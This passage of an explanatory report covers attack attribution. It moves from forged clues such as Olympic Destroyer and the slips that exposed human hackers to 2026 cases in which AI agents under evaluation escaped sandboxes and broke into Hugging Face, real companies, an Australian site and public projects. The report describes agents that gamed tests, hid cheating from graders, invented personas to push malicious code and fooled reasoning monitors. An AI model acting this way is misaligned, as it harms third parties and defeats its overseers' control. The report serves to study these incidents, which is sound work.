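*Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) surveys many attempts to forge clues, some much cleverer than others. One of the best documented attempts came in 2018, when attackers used malware called Olympic Destroyer against computers at the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Several security companies noticed similarities to the work of Chinese groups and of Lazarus, which the United States links to North Korea.

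Kaspersky's researchers reported on the company's blog, Securelist, that the part of Olympic Destroyer that destroyed files overwrote them with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes, much as an earlier Lazarus program had. They considered this weak evidence of a connection, but they found a much closer match in the "Rich header". Microsoft's programming tools add this block of data, which lists the tools that built the program and how many components each one produced, to most Windows programs. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same programmers had built both.

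The researchers tested this by comparing the header with the rest of the file:

1. They decoded the header, which described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software.
2. They found that Olympic Destroyer referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
3. They identified start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
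4. They rebuilt nearly the same program with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header.

The researchers concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus program. Another sample of the malware supported this because its header was genuine. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its recorded build time was less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels, and the attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. The researchers think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

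The forgers appear to have known how analysts work. According to Recorded Future, researchers had earlier linked Lazarus to a theft from Bangladesh's central bank through a shared file-wiping function, and Olympic Destroyer contained the same kind of clue. The attackers needed a sample and some specialist knowledge to copy the header, but they would have had to rebuild their program with the old tools to make the whole file consistent with it.

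Detecting the forgery removed the strongest evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the attackers. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called their identity an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a private network service and a hosting company that accepted Bitcoin, as the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had done before. Those clues were weak and could also have been false. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, the British government blamed Russia and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* lists the British announcement.

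The possibility of forgery can greatly reduce a clue's likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a fragment of code appears in half of one group's attacks and, by coincidence, in one in 1,000 attacks by anyone else. The fragment's likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500. If there is also a 5% chance that another attacker would plant the fragment, the ratio falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.051, or about 10. A second clue that the same forger would have planted adds almost no evidence, however rare it is.

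### Can investigators solve the attribution problem?

In 2010 William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus generally does not. *Deterrence with imperfect attribution* (2023) quotes this to illustrate the worry that governments cannot credibly threaten to retaliate against an unknown attacker. In its strongest form, this view is that attribution is a technical problem that only a redesign of the internet could help solve, because people can hide their location and investigators will eventually reach a false address or an erased log.

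Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than something investigators either solve or fail to solve. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how careful the intruder was. Governments also spend more on it when more is at stake. Investigators are usually most certain about how an intruder got in, less certain about which group it was, and least certain about who gave the order and why. Rid and Buchanan also reverse the common saying that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once, because an investigator needs to find only one of the intruder's mistakes.

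They support this with a long list of successful cases, but the list cannot show how often investigators succeed, because companies rarely publish reports about intrusions they could not attribute. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence generally came from cases where intruders made a mistake or overlooked the traces their methods would leave, so the most careful intruders are probably missing from the record.

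The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that attribution becomes easier as an attack becomes more serious. An attacker who wants to damage a well-protected target needs more preparation, which creates more opportunities for error, and the victim will investigate much harder. Stuxnet fits this argument. Its developers needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian centrifuges it targeted and probably had to test the program on similar machines, which few governments could have done. A petty fraudster needs none of this and will rarely attract a large investigation.

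Lynn's remark therefore describes minor crimes better than major attacks. But Lindsay's argument depends on serious attacks needing scarce skills and a large organisation, and it would weaken if cheap software could supply both.

### Slips, informants and payments

Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, an online drug market that hid its users' locations with the anonymity service Tor and took payment in Bitcoin. Investigators identified him through a username that someone had used to advertise the market on one web page and to ask for technical help on another. The request for help included an email address containing Ulbricht's real name. In October 2013 FBI agents found him in a San Francisco library, logged in to Silk Road as its administrator and chatting with an undercover agent. They seized his laptop before he could lock it.

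Hector Monsegur, a leading member of the hacking collective Anonymous, called himself Sabu online. He once forgot to connect to Tor before entering a chat system that the FBI had compromised, which revealed his true network address. After his arrest in 2011, Monsegur became an informant and helped the FBI find other hackers. One of them, Jeremy Hammond, had mentioned earlier arrests and other personal details in chats. Agents watched Hammond's home in Chicago and compared his movements with the times Monsegur saw the suspected account online.

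A small purchase helped investigators solve the 2016 theft of about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. They followed some of the money through several accounts to a Walmart gift card. Someone had used the card through an account in the name of Heather Morgan, who lived with Ilya Lichtenstein in New York. Investigators then searched Lichtenstein's online storage and found the keys to much of the stolen money. He later admitted the theft.

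In all these cases, investigators connected an online identity to a person's ordinary life through details such as an email address, a home or a delivery. Such methods may be less important than these cases suggest, because prosecutors can describe a suspect's slip in court more easily than a secret source. For example, the authorities have disclosed little about how they identified Dmitry Khoroshev, whom American prosecutors accuse of running LockBit. This criminal group locks files and demands a ransom, and has taken more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims. Police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, and prosecutors indicted Khoroshev three months later.

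### Naming a suspect without arresting one

TechTarget reports that Khoroshev is believed to remain in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. In 2019, American prosecutors indicted Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of another Russian group, Evil Corp. He is thought to live in Moscow, and the US government has offered $5 million for information about him. Investigators have identified and roughly located both men but cannot arrest them.

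According to TechTarget, every significant recent cybercrime conviction involved a defendant who was in a country that cooperated with the United States. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated ransoms for several groups, was sentenced in May 2026 to eight and a half years in prison after Georgia extradited him. Most of those convicted have been partners or middle-ranking members, while many leaders stay in countries that will not extradite them.

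Exposing attackers or seizing their servers can still disrupt an attack without an arrest. Careto's operators dismantled their servers within an hour of Kaspersky's 2014 report. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for almost four more months. Ransom payments to LockBit fell by 79% in the months after police seized its servers. These effects depend on operators who fear further exposure or on servers that police can reach, and the same people can start again.

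### How rarely cybercrime leads to an arrest

Campaigners often say that fewer than 1% of cybercrimes lead to an arrest. The figure comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 study by the American think tank Third Way. The study compared public arrest data with about 300,000 malicious incidents that victims report in the United States each year. Third Way's *A roadmap to strengthen US cyber enforcement* gives a more precise figure of 3 arrests for every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI.

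Third Way's *The need for better metrics on cybercrime* acknowledges that the data are incomplete. Many victims never report an attack, so the true rate could be even lower, but one arrest may account for hundreds of incidents. The US National Academies also warn against equating cybercrimes with security incidents, because some incidents do not involve a crime. The estimate is also several years old, and the FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025.

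Spain has more recent figures based on police records. La Moncloa's *In 2025, cybercrime accounted for almost 20% of all crime in Spain* (2026) gives 488,426 recorded cybercrimes, of which police solved 14.6%. They arrested or investigated 19,876 people, or about four for every 100 recorded cybercrimes. If all of these people were linked to solved cases, there were on average between three and four solved crimes per person.

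The Spanish rate leaves out unreported crimes, and La Moncloa's count combines people under arrest with those only under investigation. Almost nine in ten of the offences were scams, so the overall rate shows little about how often police catch someone who breaks into a company's network.

Even so, 14.6% is not far below the 17.4% of property crimes that American police cleared in 2025. According to the Home Office, police in England and Wales brought a charge or summons in only 7.3% of offences with a direct victim in the year to March 2026, and closed 40.9% without identifying a suspect. The countries count differently, and that year's figures for England and Wales omit fraud and computer misuse while police change their recording system. But the comparison suggests that bodily evidence does not give police a very large advantage in ordinary property crime. Cybercrime looks much less punishable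 than burglary mainly when analysts compare Third Way's arrest rate with a clearance or charge rate, which measures something different.

### What AI gives to investigators

Many hackers use forums under false names, and their posts may contain small facts about their work, home town or interests. A detective could search for someone who fits these facts, but might need hours for each account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could automate this search. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, a professional networking site. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then asked an agent with web search to identify the author.

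The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to answer in the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tried the agent on interview transcripts from scientists whose identities Anthropic had partly concealed. It appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

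The researchers then built a system that could search much larger collections. A language model extracts facts and habits from each person's posts, which the system converts into lists of numbers it can compare quickly. Another model reasons about the closest candidates, and the system answers only if its confidence is high enough. When the researchers set it so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the true matches between Hacker News and LinkedIn, compared with 0.1% for an older method and 4.4% for the new system without the reasoning step. On a harder task, linking accounts that discussed films in different parts of the forum site Reddit, it found 2.8%.

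Lermen and colleagues warn that their subjects were probably easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, since people who link to their LinkedIn profile have little interest in hiding. A careful criminal may also have no public profile. Suppose investigators ran the agent on 1,000 hackers' accounts, and only 100 of the owners had a suitable profile. If the agent identified 67% of those owners and named a wrong person as often as in the Hacker News test, it would produce about 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones. Each name would be a lead for detectives to check, like a database match in a DNA case.

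Writing style can also help identify a person. Security Boulevard's *Can AI Solve the Hacker Attribution Problem?*, by a former US Justice Department lawyer, describes tests in which AI models named the author of an anonymous passage from as few as 124 words. Investigators could use the same technique to connect a ransom note with forum posts if they had known samples of the suspect's writing. The lawyer expects the technique to add evidence to a case but not to prove one by itself.

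### What AI gives to intruders

The same article points out that intruders can have a language model write their messages, which removes many of the personal habits that investigators look for. Clumsy grammar used to suggest a foreign writer, but a model can write fluently in dozens of languages and imitate a particular person's style. An AI could plausibly make false flags more consistent too. The Olympic Destroyer attackers pasted an old header onto a new program, but a coding agent might cheaply rebuild the whole program with the old tools.

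Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes how one man, a Russian-speaking hacker known as bandcampro, used AI to run an attack in 2026. He controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. When security software began blocking his connection to them, he gave Google's Gemini coding agent a short instruction to move the operation to a new server, and the agent had the server running in six minutes. The clinic's computers did not reconnect properly at first, and it took another two and a half hours, including a break by the hacker, for the agent to confirm that they were all back.

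The new server's program kept its records only in memory, so seizing the machine and switching it off would erase them. Three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes held everything an AI needed to rebuild the operation elsewhere. The agent could also change file names, web addresses and code whenever a security company learned to recognise them. Trend Micro therefore advises defenders to look for behaviour, such as a computer contacting an unfamiliar server at regular intervals.

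The hacker wrote only 11% of the text in the logs of these sessions, and the AI wrote all of the code. An analyst who studied that code would learn more about Gemini's coding style than about the hacker's. He also worked without the programmers and administrators a similar operation might once have needed, any of whom could have become an informant. This weakens Lindsay's argument, although a small operation against a dental clinic cannot show whether one person could run an operation like Stuxnet in the same way.

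Relying on AI also exposed him. Trend Micro obtained more than 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini, covering about a month. They recorded his instructions in Russian, his targets, his password-cracking and his plans to defraud elderly people. A hacker working without AI would have had little reason to write all this down in plain language.

### Which mistakes would an AI make?

An AI acting alone would probably avoid many of the mistakes that have exposed human intruders. It would have no username from its teenage years, no holiday photographs, no lunch breaks and no grocery deliveries to a home address. But it might still boast to an informant if persuaded that the informant was an ally, and it could reveal an operator's accounts if it had access to them.

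A rogue AI might also make technical slips like Monsegur's. Trend Micro describes an attempt to break into a company using stolen credentials. It failed because the session grew too long for the model to keep track of its work. An agent that loses track like this could fail to hide its address or to delete a file. Defenders may be able to cause such errors by planting false information or hidden instructions where an intruding agent will read them.

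Copies of the same model may also repeat the same mistake. Investigators could use that mistake to trace attacks that have nothing else in common to the model, but not to whoever was running it.

A self-hosted AI leaves no records with a vendor, but it may keep its own notes and logs so that it can continue a task after a restart. Investigators who seized its machine could read them, much as Trend Micro read bandcampro's.

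## How were the AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 identified?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, nearly always during testing or training. Developers and testers identified most of these agents from their own records. The victims had much less evidence, and some did not know about the break-ins.

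### What Hugging Face learned from its own logs

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had moved through part of its production systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine alerts, first detected the attack. The intruder had planted a dataset that made one of the company's servers run hidden code, then collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys, for other parts of the network. Hugging Face removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

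The company's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, or about one every ten seconds if spread evenly over a weekend. An ordinary script could act that fast, so the volume alone showed only that the attack was automated. Investigators also saw that the actions came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and that the intruder kept moving its control channel between public services. The software appeared to be built on a framework for AI security research. They concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole attack.

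Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the intrusion. It thought the intruder might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model that had none. Both guesses were wrong. Most of the work came from a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and never released. Comparing the intruder's behaviour with that of every public model would also have failed, because nobody outside OpenAI had a sample to match it to, just as a DNA search fails when the offender is not in the database.

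### Commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face's investigators used AI agents to read the attack log, starting with leading models hosted by their vendors. The vendors' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on the company's own computers. With its help, they rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Running the model in-house also meant that none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

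OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters on the attacking agents to measure their full abilities, so the agents worked under fewer restrictions than the investigators. Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safety filters, and it advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. This is harder for small companies, which may not have the hardware to run a large open-weight model.

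### How the two companies connected their evidence

The intruders were agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant them to work without internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how they got out through Artifactory, a program for distributing software packages that the company ran on an internal server. They then looked for the test's answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

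OpenAI did not know this when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It was a Hugging Face customer and wanted to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's own security tools flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory, and nothing about the alert suggested a link with Hugging Face. The link emerged over the following day:

1. OpenAI's responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents had been storing files in a single account on an outside hosting service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.
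2. Among the files from that account, they found credentials for Hugging Face, and they contacted the company so that it could cancel them.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in.
4. Hugging Face also reported that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the same Organization 1 account, had appeared in its own investigation.

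Each clue was fairly weak alone. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public web pages, where other intruders could have found them too, and OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The password to the Organization 1 account had also leaked, so anyone might have used it. A customer's server name could mean that the customer was the attacker, was another victim or had been framed. But an unrelated intruder was very unlikely to produce all three clues by coincidence, and anyone faking them would have needed to know about OpenAI's internal server and the agents' storage account.

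OpenAI could then settle the question by reading its own records of the test, which covered the attack from the agents' side. The analysts who studied Olympic Destroyer had no such records. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, ten days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The announcement came this quickly largely because OpenAI was investigating its own machines and chose to come forward.

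The account of how the companies made the link comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have not checked it. OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their review, published by METR (2026), covered 26 June to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation process.

### Earlier warnings and a missed copy

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, agents began using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

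On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. The test resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again. OpenAI staff had noticed the activity and knew which test it came from, but the managers responsible for security incidents did not realise how important the message board was. OpenAI therefore identified the actor easily but failed to act on what it knew.

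The alert of 19 July also involved some luck. The activity that triggered it targeted OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had done nothing conspicuous after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

After OpenAI identified the models responsible, it still had to find every running copy. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped. They had missed another saved version from the same family, which was getting little use, even though OpenAI owned the weights and controlled the machines. They later found it and shut it down on 29 July.

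### Which agent did it, and why?

Many of OpenAI's test runs logged in to Artifactory with the same shared credential, so a login record alone could not show which agent had acted. On 19 July, a different research model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make itself an administrator. An investigator who saw only the key would probably have blamed a single intruder for both the earlier agents' actions and this model's.

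OpenAI's records of individual runs allowed much finer distinctions. The research model was responsible for the main chain of attacks, while agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played smaller parts. One Sol agent created a new repository on Hugging Face, another ran code on a different server, and another read ten protected rows from a dataset. These findings depend on records that the agents could not alter. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to hide cheating from the software that graded them, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

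The records also helped explain the motive, which Rid and Buchanan consider among the hardest things to establish about an intrusion. Nobody had ordered the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they could not solve the tasks honestly. Hugging Face could see which files the intruder took, but it had no way to know that the intruder took them because of a test.

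### Claude's intrusions, which two victims had missed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs took place in April.

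Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July, when it published its findings, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's review, the organisations might never have learned of the break-ins. The intrusions used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, that many human intruders also use, so there was little to distinguish an AI from a human.

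All three incidents began with a hacking exercise in which Claude had to find hidden text on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

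In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public library of Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, including one at a security company. Claude then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. PyPI's security software removed the package automatically, which did not require identifying its author. Anthropic later connected the package to Claude.

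Anthropic's first review missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set that the first search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It would miss any intrusion that left no transcript, or that Claude, which was checking the work of other versions of itself, did not recognise as an intrusion.

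### Questioning and rerunning a suspect

Anthropic also changed its explanation of why Claude had attacked real companies. In July it wrote that Claude believed they were part of the exercise, which was the explanation Claude gave in its written reasoning. Anthropic later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements. It now thinks the models dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet, because it got in the way of the task.

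Researchers got much of the evidence for this by restarting Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, changing what it saw and watching what it did next. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it generally continued the attack. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. When they questioned it afterward about what it had done, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

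In the same kind of test, the research model that had stopped on its own continued attacking in most reruns, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. A single run can be a poor guide to what the same model will do next time. Investigators need both the model's weights and a full transcript for these reruns, and they would have neither if they found only the victim's logs.

Monitoring software can also rely too much on a model's explanation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

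### One testing company behind several cases

The Israeli company Irregular built the exercises in all four Claude incidents. ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology and security, lists two other cases from Irregular's test environments, one that Meta disclosed and one that OpenAI reported on 4 August involving its own models. Google's agents were also taking one of Irregular's tests when they broke into three companies in May.

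*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Its model, Gemini, had been attacking a fictional company that again shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public code collection in the other two, then stopped after identifying the companies as real. Google says it contacted the affected organisations, but it has not said whether any had already noticed the attacks.

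Much less is known about Meta's case. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta has not named the company or disclosed whether the model exposed any data. The Information, a technology news site, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

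These cases share a testing company and a similar mistake, so they are closer to one failure that affected several developers than to independent evidence of how often agents break out. The similarity also made the later cases easier to find, because Anthropic and Irregular knew which other tests to check once they understood the problem.

### An alert from anonymous traffic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, identified its own case within days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, the anonymity network. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

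The agent, running Mythos 5, had turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Tor would have hidden AISI's address from GitHub, but it made the traffic stand out on AISI's own network. When an agent runs on somebody else's machine, the host is usually watching the outgoing connection, whereas a human intruder at home has no employer doing so. Hiding from the victim can therefore make an agent easier for its host to find.

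AISI completed the identification using its run records. Staff combined automated searches with expert reading and counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, starting on 25 July. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment.

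The people on GitHub recognised an attack, but identifying the model behind the fake identities required AISI's records. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them, so it would have been wrong to attribute the accounts to a single agent.

AISI could run these tests because the developers treated it as a trusted partner and switched off their safety filters for it. The developers could plausibly make a similar arrangement for vetted investigators such as those at Hugging Face.

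### A known agent and a disputed hack in Australia

Nobody disputes that the agent in the Australian case was OpenAI's. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates the event to 18 June 2026, when the agent was researching public spending on medicines and entered non-public parts of a statistics website run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Officials said the agent got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server. It did not reach anyone's medical records.

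OpenAI learned of the access in mid-August, while checking its earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a general inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public on 23 September. OpenAI apologised and said it had waited so that it could give a full account. The government may also have been slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

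The dispute is over whether the agent hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examined old copies of the website in a public internet archive. The website's own code sent anyone who asked for Medicare statistics to a guest entrance that required no password. The same code may have published the internal file names that Albanese mentioned. The files the agent wrote might have been chart images, which the site had created automatically for every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that this would count as a hack in the normal sense.

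The archive shows how the site was set up, but not what the agent did there or how it responded to the blocks. The agent's activity logs would probably show that, but neither OpenAI nor the government has released them. Identifying the actor has therefore not been enough to establish what offence, if any, took place.

### Agents that outsiders traced

Outsiders have also linked agents to OpenAI before the company said anything. On 4 September, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) explains that the agents were taking a web research test and had learned to pass messages by editing public wikis, which are websites anyone can change. These agents had permission to use the web, and the researchers think they were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

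Most of the activity was on a largely dormant German programming wiki, where agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The researchers had several kinds of evidence about who was running the agents:

- According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have chosen such a name.
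- About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses, as ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports. Azure has a great many other customers, so this is class evidence.
- The agents stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI web addresses looked at the wiki. An impostor would have found this much harder to arrange, because it depended on OpenAI's staff turning up.

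Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. The outsiders had identified the right company without seeing any of its records. They could not tell which model or runs were responsible, even though they had unusually good evidence in the thousands of public messages the agents had written.

Other people used those messages to look for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes other finds, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. Vanderbilt University's public visitor statistics for its website showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. The statistics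 also recorded the agents' search queries and somebody's access key for FBI crime data, because the agents had put both into the addresses they requested.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a web-scanning service to link more activity to the same groups of agents. In May and June, the agents had tried standard attack techniques on an Australian health agency, an American university library and a public data site, although their task was only to retrieve information. Martin reports that OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing, and that the review would take months.

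### The cases compared

The last column of the table shows how long after the first known access someone identified the agent or its developer, unless the entry gives a different starting point.

| Target and date of access | Did the victim notice? | Who named the AI | Main evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Yes | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | Matching credentials, server name and outside account, then test records | 9 days |
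| Three organisations (Claude), from April | Two had not; Anthropic had not reached the third by 30 July | Anthropic | Review of test transcripts | Up to about 3 months |
| Further target (Claude), January | Not disclosed | Anthropic | Transcripts missed by the first review | About 7 months |
| Public software project (AISI's test), 25–28 July | Yes, the maintainer refused the code | AISI | Tor alert, then test records | Up to 3 days |
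| Unnamed company (Meta), date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Meta; The Information named the model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Three companies (Google), May | Not disclosed | Irregular and Google | Not disclosed in detail | About 2 to 3 months |
| Australian Medicare website, 18 June | Apparently not | OpenAI | Review of past training and testing | About 2 months, then 4 weeks to tell the government |
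| German wiki, about two months including June | Yes, moderators deleted pages | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed | Account names, network addresses, timing of visits | About 3 months after the deletions began |

Some agents were identified quickly, through a live alert or because a victim and a developer compared evidence. Others were identified only after a developer had another reason to search its old records. For Anthropic and the Australian case, that reason was the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruder, several of the other cases might still be unknown.

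### The intrusions missing from the record

The table includes only cases in which somebody noticed the activity and worked out whose agent was responsible. Usually a developer or tester held records of the agent's actions, searched them and then told the public. Cases drop out at each of these steps. OpenAI's staff knew about the German wiki for weeks before outsiders made it public, and Google's case became public about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers. Nolan notes that no American law requires companies to disclose such incidents, although the European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious ones to regulators.

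This selection could make the known cases badly unrepresentative. Suppose that agents on their developers' machines and self-hosted agents each carried out 100 intrusions, and that investigators identified the agent in 60 of the first group and 3 of the second. About 95% of the known cases would then involve developers' machines, although the true share was half. These numbers are invented, and self-hosted intrusions may be rare. But the known cases can't establish that, because they would look much the same if self-hosted intrusions were common and investigators seldom identified the agent.

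A volunteer group called Swarmchasers has found likely traces of AI agents on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds are only a handful of posts, and nobody has independently confirmed many of them. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote, but for most of the newly found sites they have not been able to determine which company was running the agents. They also have no way to search for agents that post nothing.

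The known agents also made little effort to hide from their developers. They were working to finish a test, and most of their deception was aimed at graders, moderators or the people they were attacking. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal evidence of its intrusions. An agent that expected its developer to search the transcripts might try harder to hide its actions.

Hugging Face's first theory was that its intruder was an open-weight model on rented computers. That case would have been harder, because no developer would have found matching credentials in its own files or had a transcript to read. Investigators would still have had the attack log, the Organization 1 account and the other outside services that the agents used to pass on commands and data. They could have asked those services for login and payment records, as they would with a human intruder, but might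 have found only more stolen accounts.

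## Can an AI's output show which model produced it?

Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded actions to study and still guessed wrongly about what kind of model had broken in. Researchers are developing methods to make such guesses more reliable. Most of these methods rely on how a language model writes: one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each chosen from probabilities that the model's weights determine. Models with different training have different probabilities, so they tend to use different words, layouts and ways of solving a problem. Researchers call these tendencies a model's fingerprint, although they are statistical and so more like handwriting.

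### Recognising a model from its writing

The simplest method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Researchers give every candidate model the same prompts, train the classifier to predict which model wrote each reply, and then test it on new replies. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shuffling the words in each reply reduced the classifier's accuracy very little. This suggests that much of the evidence is in which words a model uses, rather than their order.

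Two experiments tested how well this evidence survives rewriting. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used general questions and one model from each of eight families. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) used financial-risk summaries written by seven models. The table shows how often each classifier identified the right model.

| Text the classifier read | Modarres and colleagues, 8 models | Armstrong, 7 models |
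|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 98.7% |
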